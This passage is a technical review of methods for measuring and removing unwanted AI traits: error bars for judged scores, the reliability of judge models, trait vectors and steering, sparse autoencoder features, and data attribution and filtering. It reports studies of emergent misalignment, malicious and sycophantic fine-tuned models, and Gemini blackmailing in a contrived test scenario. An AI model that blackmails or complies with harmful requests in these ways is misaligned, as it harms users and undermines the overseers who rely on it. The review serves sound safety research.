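where n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. The standard error grows by the square root of this factor. In the invented example, it takes these values:

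| Correlation between answers to a question | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 7.8 |

An average can hide large differences between questions. When Schreiber and Goldstein compared GPT-4o trained on insecure code with GPT-4o trained on secure code, the gap in alignment averaged 11.7 points over the eight questions, but it was 32.1 points on a question about the model's wish and 2.1 points on one from a user who has had enough of her husband. An average can also hide differences between answers. One of Grant and colleagues' defended models averaged 33 for malice, but 30% of its answers scored 50 or more.

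Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the scores for each question first, then calculating the standard error from those averages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also warns that treating repeated answers as independent makes the error look too small. Grant and colleagues treat them as independent in their published error bars. They report a score of 34.3 with a standard error of 1.9 for the model trained on moderately malicious answers. If answers to the same question were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be about 6. The large difference between this model and the one trained on openly malicious answers would still be clear, but a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

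More questions usually help more than more answers. Miller splits the variance of the average into two parts,

SE² = (B + W/K) / Q

where B is the variance between questions, W is the variance among answers to the same question, K is the number of answers per question and Q is the number of questions. With a correlation of 0.5 in the invented example, B and W are both about 612. Going from 10 to 100 answers per question lowers the standard error only from 5.8 to 5.6. Spreading the original 200 answers over 40 questions lowers it to 4.3.

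Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. For instance, a model that answers each question maliciously 30% of the time might never do so at temperature 0.

Comparing two models on the same questions is a better way to gain precision. If each model's average has a standard error of 5.8, the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of 8.2. Miller's paired calculation uses the difference between the models' scores on each question, which reduces the standard error to 5.8 if the scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions. Grant and colleagues use paired tests over their 20 questions for some of their smaller effects.

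These corrections are still approximate with so few questions. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for methods based on groups of related observations. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known answers and found that standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 independent questions. If none of 20 independent answers is misaligned, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0 to about 16%.

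### Variation between training runs

These calculations all concern one trained model. A claim about a dataset or a defence also has to allow for chance in training, such as the order of the examples. Researchers control this with a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. If the model's true average varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points, a single run estimates the effect of the training with a standard error of √(5.8² + 6²), or about 8.3 points.

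Schreiber and Goldstein trained all but one of their 12 open models with two seeds. Two models showed significant emergent misalignment with the first seed and five with the second. On a ten-point scale, the version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained on insecure code scored 0.33 points below the version trained on secure code in one run and 0.37 points above it in the other. Kaczér and colleagues' main results come from single runs, so small differences between their defences are weak evidence that one works better than another.

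Grant and colleagues repeated runs with the same seed for six models. The answers were identical each time, and the judge's averages moved by at most 0.4 points. The judge was therefore consistent, but these repeats don't measure how results vary across seeds.

Additional runs don't correct for an unintended difference between datasets. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

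### Checking the judge

A judge can give consistent scores that are wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) distinguishes a judge's agreement with itself from its agreement with people. Schreiber and Goldstein's judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave 94% of answers the same score all three times it rated them. But on 100 answers, its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini was only 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of the answers a score at one end of the scale, compared with 39% for Claude.

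In a much larger check, Grant and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rescore 192,000 of their answers. Llama's scores significantly reversed none of the 5,005 significant differences between models in the original judge's scores, but the size of the scores was less stable. Llama's average malice scores were typically 8.3 points higher than the original judge's, and 31.9 points higher for one model. Kaczér and colleagues likewise found that replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the judge could shift the scores but left the ranking of defences stable. Scores from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly unless the studies used the same judge.

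Judges agree less about coherence. Of the answers that Grant and colleagues tested for malice, GPT-4.1-mini gave 3.8% a coherence score below 50, while Llama gave 9.1% a score that low. So the choice of judge can change how many answers a coherence threshold removes.

Two language models may also agree because they share blind spots. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 model judges with human raters on texts in eight languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 to 66% as high as the agreement among people. Most of this gap disappeared on a rubric with a verifiable answer. The benchmarks did not test malice or sycophancy, but rating sycophancy in particular requires the kind of subjective judgement on which the models did worst.

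Few trait studies compare their judge's scores with human ratings. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed human raters pairs of answers, one that the judge had scored below 20 and one that it had scored above 70. The raters agreed with the judge on 91% of the pairs. This is good evidence that the judge can tell a clearly malicious or sycophantic answer from a harmless one, but it doesn't show that scores between 20 and 70 are reliable, and many partly successful defences produce scores in that range.

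## Extracting a trait vector and checking what it measures

A judge can score a trait only after a model has written an answer. With a trait vector, researchers can look for the trait in the model's activations and change those activations to see whether the behaviour changes too. Most recent studies extract vectors with some version of Chen and colleagues' method.

### From opposed prompts to a vector

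The method starts with the name of a trait and a short description. In *PERSONA*, a study of personality control, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each description into five pairs of system prompts, 40 questions and a rubric for the judge. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other discourages it. The researchers used half the questions for extraction and the other half for testing.

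The model under study answers each extraction question under both kinds of prompt. With 20 questions and five prompt pairs, this gives 100 answers that should show the trait and 100 that should not. Some answers won't match their prompt, for instance because a model told to be malicious refuses, so a judge scores the answers and researchers discard the failures. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, extracted a vector for altruism and kept a pair of answers only if one scored at least 50 for altruism and the other below 50. Keeping or dropping whole pairs makes each question contribute equally to both groups, so its subject matter largely cancels out in the subtraction that follows.

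Researchers then run the model over the remaining answers and record the activation of every answer token at every layer. For each answer, they average these activations over the tokens. The trait vector at layer ℓ is the difference between the means of the two groups:

v_ℓ = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h_ℓ(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h_ℓ(x)

Here h_ℓ(x) is the average activation for answer x. The first sum runs over D⁺, the answers with the trait, and the second over D⁻, the answers without it.

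This gives one vector per layer, or 28 for Qwen2.5-7B. To choose among them, researchers steer the model with each one. While the model writes its answers, they replace the activation h_ℓ with

h_ℓ + αv_ℓ

where the coefficient α sets the strength, and they pick the layer at which steering raises the judge's score most. Grant and colleagues and Sun and Zhang both used layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the best layer was most often 20 for Qwen3-8B but 15 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, so the search has to be repeated for each model. It took up to about 13 hours per trait on one graphics processor.

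### Reading, steering and measuring a shift

Suppose that activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. If the mean activation is (4, 3) on answers with the trait and (1, −1) on answers without it, the trait vector is

v = (4, 3) − (1, −1) = (3, 4)

and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. To read how strongly an activation expresses the trait, we calculate how far it lies along v, which is its projection onto v. An activation of (2, 1) projects to (2·3 + 1·4)/5 = 2. If the activation on the same prompt is (5, 5) after fine-tuning, it projects to (5·3 + 5·4)/5 = 7. Fine-tuning has moved the model 5 units along the trait vector.

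Steering could have produced the same change, since adding v once to (2, 1) also gives (5, 5). But a projection measures movement along only one direction. An activation of (9, 2) also has a projection of 7, although it is 5 units away from (5, 5). Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's activations a great deal without changing their projection onto a particular vector.

These calculations correspond to the three main uses of a trait vector. For reading, Lambert describes projecting the activation of the last prompt token onto the vector. This predicts, before the model has written anything, how strongly the trait will appear. Sun and Zhang instead averaged the activations over the tokens of each finished answer, in six games that mostly involved sharing money. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both the judge's altruism ratings and the projections. Prompts that encouraged selfishness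 gave much the same results as no prompt, either because the model was selfish by default or because selfishness isn't simply the opposite direction to altruism.

Steering with the same vector changed the model's decisions. When the model had $100 and could give any amount to another player, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a steering coefficient of 3.

Researchers measure the effect of fine-tuning by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' projections onto the trait vector on the same prompts. They can use related calculations to rank training examples by how far they are likely to push a model towards the trait, and can add the vector during training as a defence.

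Neither projections nor coefficients have standard units. Sun and Zhang do not divide by the vector's length, so in the example above their formula would give 10 and 35 instead of 2 and 7. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale each vector to a fraction of the model's typical activation length, so their coefficient of 0.5 can't be compared directly with Sun and Zhang's coefficient of 3.

### Why steering is better evidence than correlation

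If the malicious answers used for extraction are also shorter and blunter than the kind ones, the subtraction leaves differences in length and bluntness in the vector along with the difference in malice. Projections onto the vector will then correlate with judged malice even if they mostly measure bluntness.

Steering is a stronger test because it adds the vector to the activations while the prompt and the weights stay the same. If the model becomes more malicious, the vector caused the change. This doesn't prove that a model made malicious by fine-tuning uses the same direction. A further test is to subtract the vector from the fine-tuned model's activations and see whether it becomes less malicious.

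Subtracting a trait vector often works less well than adding it. When Sun and Zhang steered away from altruism, the model became slightly more selfish as the coefficient fell to −2. Below −2, it offered more money in two of the games.

A vector's apparent effect also depends on how the outcome is measured. At a coefficient of 5, altruism ratings in a game about making amends were three times as high as without steering, but the amount offered rose by only 50%. In a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust, steering with a forgiveness vector made the model's answers sound more forgiving to the judge, but the model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence cautiously and sent around $30. If Sun and Zhang had relied on the judge alone, they would have concluded that the vector made the model act more forgivingly. When a trait has countable effects, such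 as money sent or letters capitalised, researchers should measure those too.

### Traits that resist extraction or steering

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the July 2026 audit of open models, applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It calls a trait natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 for it and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if it starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. A trait is intractable if it starts below 70 and steering adds less than that, or if the researchers can't extract a usable vector.

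| | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

The effect of steering varied widely. In Qwen3-8B, steering raised the score for hyperbole by 42 points on average but left respectfulness almost unchanged. In gpt-oss-20b, adding the vector for humour lowered the humour score by 27 points. The models' natural traits were mostly ones that developers want. Of 17 traits relevant to conversations with a clinician, both models showed the same six by default, and a psychologist had rated all six as desirable.

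A "natural" label is weak evidence of the vector's quality, because a trait that already scores 95 has almost no room to rise. Feng and colleagues' results show that subtracting the vector can test such traits. Adding their calmness vector raised the model's calmness score only from 96.1 to 96.6, but subtracting it lowered the score to 54.8. The audit did not use subtraction systematically. It also averaged gains over several layers, so some traits it labels intractable might respond to steering at the best layer.

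Safety training can prevent extraction. In the audit, researchers could not extract a vector for evil from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the malicious answers. They therefore took a vector from a publicly available version fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. Adding it to the original model at layer 14 raised the average evil score to 61.6, though answers varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 44. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content, and then refused. Failure to extract a vector is therefore weak evidence that a model has no direction for the trait.

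### Vectors across training and across prompts

Comparing projections before and after fine-tuning makes sense only if the vector represents roughly the same trait in both models. In May 2026, Moskvoretskii and colleagues provided some evidence on this from pretraining, a much longer stretch of training. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex, malicious in one version and kind in the other, and had the model continue sentences such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet.

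Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after about 13 billion of roughly 6 trillion tokens. The directions may have existed earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text. Humour took much longer and was still hard to steer at the end of pretraining.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. They could still steer the finished chat model, although later vectors generally worked better. For evil and sycophancy, much of the drop in steering effect came during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished chat version. Because vectors do not always persist through training, researchers should extract the vector again after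 a fine-tuning run that is long or changes the model heavily, and compare it with the original.

The prompts used for extraction also affect the vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories. Every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so they were more than 60 degrees apart. Each vector still raised evil scores in all three formats, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. In OLMo-3, for example, the dialogue vector rarely led to sadism. Changing the judge that filtered the answers had much less effect, and vectors for the same trait had similarities of at least 0.93. Several quite different directions can therefore make a model malicious, and each extraction finds one of them, so it is misleading to call any of them "the"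 malice vector.

### Overlap between traits

Vectors for different traits often point in partly similar directions. Feng and colleagues found a positive similarity between the vectors for nervousness and carelessness, perhaps because text about anxious people often mentions lapses of attention. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during pretraining.

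Overlap between trait vectors makes projections harder to interpret. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.4, moving a model 5 units along one also moves it 2 units along the other. A model that has only become ruder may therefore appear to have become more malicious. Researchers can check for this by projecting the model's shift onto the vectors for several related traits.

The effect of adding two vectors at once is also hard to predict. The audit tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, including evil with sycophancy, both traits were steerable alone but became much weaker together. The audit always added both vectors at full strength, so some of these failures may come from pushing the activations too far.

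### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to name a trait before they can extract a vector for it. A sparse autoencoder can also find features linked to traits that nobody thought to look for. Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from a middle layer as the model read pretraining text. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning the model on bad data. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activation increased most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

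Several of the ten features were related to sarcasm, but they had different effects. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas adding a satire feature caused factual errors. A single misalignment vector would blend these behaviours.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment, becoming more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. In the main experiments, it separated all the aligned models from all the misaligned ones. However, Wang and colleagues chose the feature because it was more active in misaligned models, and they note that they already knew which behaviour to look for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still among the top 100. This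 makes it more plausible that the method could detect an unexpected trait, although confirming a feature's effect still requires a test for the behaviour.

A large increase in a feature's activity doesn't prove that the feature causes anything. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, proposed a better way to shortlist features. For a given answer, they estimate a feature's contribution as

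δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where d is the feature's direction, a is the activation on a prompt token, ā is the model's average activation and g is the gradient of the loss on that answer with respect to a. The first product measures how much the feature could change the answer's probability, and the second how active it is compared with the average. If they are −0.2 and 3, δ is 0.6, so resetting the feature to its average level would raise the loss by about 0.6.

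Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared this estimate for 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. The 100 features with the largest differences included more that could steer the model than the 100 features whose activity had changed most. They repeated the analysis on a model that tended to validate users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first for both models. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. A feature that clearly affects one trait may therefore not be specific to that trait.

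Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, describes one linked to ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. But many of the features that best restored alignment rarely caused misalignment when subtracted from the original model. A trait vector for malice probably combines a rise in malicious features with a fall in helpful ones, and a projection onto it can't show which of the two has changed.

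Getting this extra detail requires training a large second network and interpreting its features, whereas a trait vector needs only a few hundred answers. Interpretation can also introduce bias. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks features by how much their activity changed, then selects some by hand, prioritizing descriptions that mention harmful content, deception or sarcasm. This procedure is likely to find the same personas that earlier studies described. A trait vector is easier to start with for a known trait such as sycophancy, while autoencoder features are more useful when a model has changed in ways that nobody can yet name.

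### Checks before trusting a vector

Any large change to a model's activations can alter its answers, so researchers should compare a trait vector with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made this comparison at five points in OLMo-3's pretraining. They also built control vectors from the original answers with the "trait" and "no trait" labels randomly swapped. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls. The July 2026 audit had no such controls, so some of its smaller gains may be unrelated to the trait.

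*Related traits.* A random vector is a weak control because it rarely points towards anything relevant. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically only about 0.02. A vector for a related trait is a stricter control. If a rudeness vector of the same length raises malice scores as much as the malice vector does, the malice vector isn't specific to malice. Grant and colleagues make a similar comparison in their training experiments, using a sycophancy vector scaled to the length of their malice vector.

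*Held-out questions.* As with any trait score, the test questions should not be used in any earlier step, including choosing the layer and the coefficient. Some should also differ in format from the earlier questions, such as a dialogue instead of a direct question, because vectors depend so much on format.

*Coherence.* Strong steering can raise a trait score while making the answers incoherent. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a steered model continue a sentence about how Alex would advise someone on influencing others. The model wrote that Alex would tell them to kill people, then drifted into an unrelated story about a man just out of prison. The judge gave the text 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence. Sun and Zhang's model began to switch between English and Chinese at high coefficients, and its choices no longer matched its stated reasons, so Sun and Zhang based most of their analysis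 on coefficients between −3 and 3.

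## Finding the training examples that carry a trait

Before fine-tuning a model, a developer can screen the dataset for examples that are likely to give the model an unwanted trait, then remove or change them. Reading the data misses many of these examples. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that resemble ordinary training data but have unexpected effects. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

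Ye and colleagues showed 21 machine learning researchers a sample of these datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each one causes. When only the behaviour the search had targeted counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Many datasets cause several of the behaviours, and when any of these counted as correct, the researchers scored 63% and GPT-5.6 scored 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. The search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so people would probably do better on ordinary data.

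### Projection difference

A trait vector allows more systematic screening. For each training example, researchers have the original model write its own answer to the prompt. They then calculate how much further the training answer lies along the trait vector than the model's own answer does. Chen and colleagues introduced this measure, the projection difference, in 2025. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write it as

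P = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the trait vector, x is the prompt, y is the training answer, y′ is the model's own answer and a is the activation on an answer.

Suppose v has length 1, the training answer has a projection of 7 onto v, and the model's own answer has a projection of 2. The difference is 5, so training on the example pushes the model towards the trait. But if the prompt asks for a villain's speech, both projections might be 7. The difference is then 0, because the model would have written something equally malicious anyway.

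A version that takes less compute, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and ranks examples by v · a(x, y), the projection of the training answer alone. It would flag the villain's speech. Both measures need only the original model, so developers can use them before any training. Faults in the vector affect both measures, so a malice vector that partly measures rudeness will flag rude answers.

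### Influence on a trait

Influence methods estimate how training on an example would change a model's behaviour. Researchers choose a number φ that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a harmful answer to a test question. The influence of a training example z is

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇φ is the gradient of φ with respect to the weights and ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example. H is a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction.

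Suppose a model has only two weights, with ∇φ = (3, 1) and ∇ℓ(z) = (−2, 1). If we ignore H, the influence is −(3·(−2) + 1·1) = 5, so training on z would increase φ. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, H⁻¹ divides the first entry of ∇ℓ(z) by 4, and the influence falls to 0.5. Real models have far too many weights for an exact calculation, so researchers approximate H, usually with a method called EK-FAC. They also compute the gradients on a model already fine-tuned on the data, so a developer needs a trial run before the real one.

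If φ comes from a single test answer, the most influential examples may simply share its words. Concept Influence, which Kowal and colleagues proposed in February 2026, instead sets φ to the projection of the model's activation onto a trait vector. They also show that projection difference roughly approximates Concept Influence but ignores H and how a change in the weights affects different prompts differently.

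### Ranking, filtering and retraining

To test a ranking, researchers remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and measure the trait. Kowal and colleagues did this with four datasets, each half harmless and half faulty. The faulty halves contained abnormal opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths answers with logical mistakes. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset, for both malice and sycophancy.

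Projection difference also did better than ordinary influence functions when the bad data resembled the trait, as with medical advice and opinions. It was unreliable on the maths data, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. This is probably because a mistake in a calculation doesn't look malicious, so a malice vector barely detects it. Projection difference and the vector filter were much faster than the influence methods. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and about 1,170 with either influence method, not counting the time to estimate H.

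Kowal and colleagues also ranked the examples in OASST1, a public collection of human-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and a malice score of 0.8. Because these malice scores are all low, the result is weak evidence about stronger traits.

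Rosser and Lee found that the methods ranked in a different order. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest, and trained a model on the rest.

| Method | Share of bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
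| Similarity of activation shifts | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge probably did so well because risky financial advice is easy to tell apart from ordinary chat. Influence functions removed slightly more of the bad advice than comparing activation shifts did, but left twice as much misalignment. Some bad examples must therefore contribute more to misalignment than others.

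Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured this directly. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%. They repeated each experiment with 12 seeds, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, was much less useful than influence for ranking the examples, which were all harmful.

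A five-point drop is still small. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, with nothing else mixed in, produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. Removing the worst examples from a uniformly bad dataset therefore won't make it safe.

Influence scores also transfer poorly between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. The scores therefore work best when developers calculate them on the model they plan to train.

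### Attribution through features

Ranking training examples doesn't show why they matter, so Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to group the examples by the features they activate, then added up each group's influence. For a fine-tuned model's answer about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions gave high influence to features for legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence instead gave high influence to features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and the examples that activated them came mostly from the malicious half of the data.

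*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026) uses features to look for the origins of emergent misalignment. It takes 23 features that make models misaligned when used for steering, and ranks a million web documents by how strongly they activate each feature. The documents come from an open pretraining collection, used as a substitute for the models' undisclosed data. The highest-ranked documents include descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic commentary.

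Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents increased that feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases, but human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Models trained on documents lightly edited into answers to prompts gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and the model that reached 4.6% also gave 32% incoherent ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the documents. Training Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 of these pairs produced 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for pairs inspired by random documents. The form of the training data therefore matters as well as its content, and screening only by feature activity would flag many villain stories that do little harm.

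### Concepts that separate preferred from rejected answers

Some training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for what a model will learn from such pairs. Researchers don't need to name a trait in advance to use it.

They first group sparse-autoencoder features that tend to be active together, and treat each group as a concept. They then sort the answer pairs into clusters by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer is preferred. For each pair i and concept m, they calculate a score uᵢₘ. A feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over the concept's features. For each cluster k, the test compares the mean score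 inside the cluster with the mean outside it:

Δₖₘ = mean(uᵢₘ inside k) − mean(uᵢₘ outside k)

The comparison with other clusters matters because preferred answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. Welch's test then divides Δ by its standard error:

t = Δ / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations inside and outside the cluster, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs. Suppose the means are 0.30 and 0.10, both standard deviations are 0.5, and there are 400 pairs inside and 10,000 outside. Then Δ is 0.20 and t is about 7.8, far more than chance would normally produce.

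Bhalla and colleagues keep a result only if Δ has the same sign in two separate halves of the data. This check is weak on its own, since a chance difference passes it about half the time. They applied the test to Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs according to Goodfire, the interpretability company that published the work. For better evidence, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and compared the predicted changes in concepts with the actual ones. The predictions explained 90% of the variance. A second version of the test, which starts from particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci itself, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour on unrelated prompts.

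The test showed that Dolci rewards compliance with some unsafe requests, and models trained on it became easier to misuse. The test also found sycophantic answers to physics questions. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes a cluster of fan-fiction requests in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. Preference training made OLMo more willing to write such stories, a change few people would think to test for.

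Finding these examples was not always enough to remove the behaviour. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the questionable fan fiction, preference training still tended to increase the behaviour. They found many more stories of the same kind in data from an earlier stage of training.

Filtering worked better in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which examines a harmful behaviour that OLMo 2 7B learned from its 378,000 preference pairs. The model complied with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the difference between the activations on compliant and refusing answers, then ranked the pairs by their similarity to this vector. Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on the top-ranked pairs reduced them by 78%, with a small loss in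 maths performance. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing the data from the worst four reduced harmful answers by 84%. Once the researchers had the vector, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a judge.

### Why filtering often failed on Gemini

In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported that filtering the fine-tuning data to remove a trait often works poorly. The researchers studied three of Gemini's traits: negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, disbelief that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The result is surprising because Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, and not from reinforcement learning.

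They used 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data to train a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and varied which teacher models wrote the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were the original answers in OLMo's data, which two other models had written. Negative emotion decreased with the new prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

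The researchers had started with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. Their results on date confusion and blackmail narrow the list.

| Possible reason | What the results imply |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter | Still possible |
| The remaining answers pass on the trait by subliminal learning | Unlikely, because teacher and student started from different weights |
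| The data tells the model that it is Gemini, a character it knows from pretraining | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The remaining answers still fit an assistant that has the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the right behaviour in the test unclear, so the model falls back on pretraining | Ruled out, because changing only the answers changed the behaviour |
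| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Ruled out for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Ruled out, because other teachers' answers removed it |

The prompts were rejected as an explanation for other traits, but they may still explain negative emotion. The evidence against subliminal learning is also inconclusive, because Tang and colleagues observed weak transfer between small models with different starting weights.

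The next experiment compared replacing answers with deleting them. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. Date confusion disappeared when the researchers used OLMo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest, but hardly changed when they deleted these prompts and kept Gemini's other answers. The same happened for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play. Replacement answers show the model a different way to behave. After deletion, the model's behaviour on such prompts comes from the teacher's other answers. The researchers could not tell whether the model generalises from milder examples or infers what kind of assistant would write the remaining answers.

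The model trained on OLMo's answers spotted the opportunity for blackmail slightly less often, but it was also the least likely to blackmail when it had spotted one. Weaker capability therefore doesn't fully explain why it blackmailed less.

Rosser and Lee found similar failures in OLMo 3 with seven habits, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples in a 25,000-example dataset by several methods and removed the top 10% or 25%. This generally worked no better than removing examples at random, except for refusal of harmful requests. Removing the top 10% did not make the model use phrases like "your feelings are valid" less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained them. Removing the bold markers from every training answer did not make the model use bold in a smaller share of its answers.

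Their rankings had worked on the financial advice, so poor detection probably isn't the whole explanation. Training only on coding problems also brought out all of the habits except refusal, though some less strongly. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had learned most of them before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any chat data brings them out. But their short training runs produced a rather poor assistant, so some of the measured change may only reflect the model getting better at holding a conversation.

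### Filtering, rewriting or keeping the data

Filtering is most promising when the trait comes from a distinct part of the data and the model didn't already have it before fine-tuning. Risky financial advice mixed into ordinary chats is one example, and pairs that reward harmful compliance are another. Developers should compare filtering with removing the same number of examples at random, because random removal can lower misalignment by itself.

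Rewriting the answers makes more sense when the prompts are useful but the answers share a teacher's habits. The new answers should show the wanted behaviour in the same situations. They should also come from a teacher without the trait, because the Gemini students' scores tended to follow their teachers'. Deleting a surface marker such as bold text may not be enough to remove the trait.

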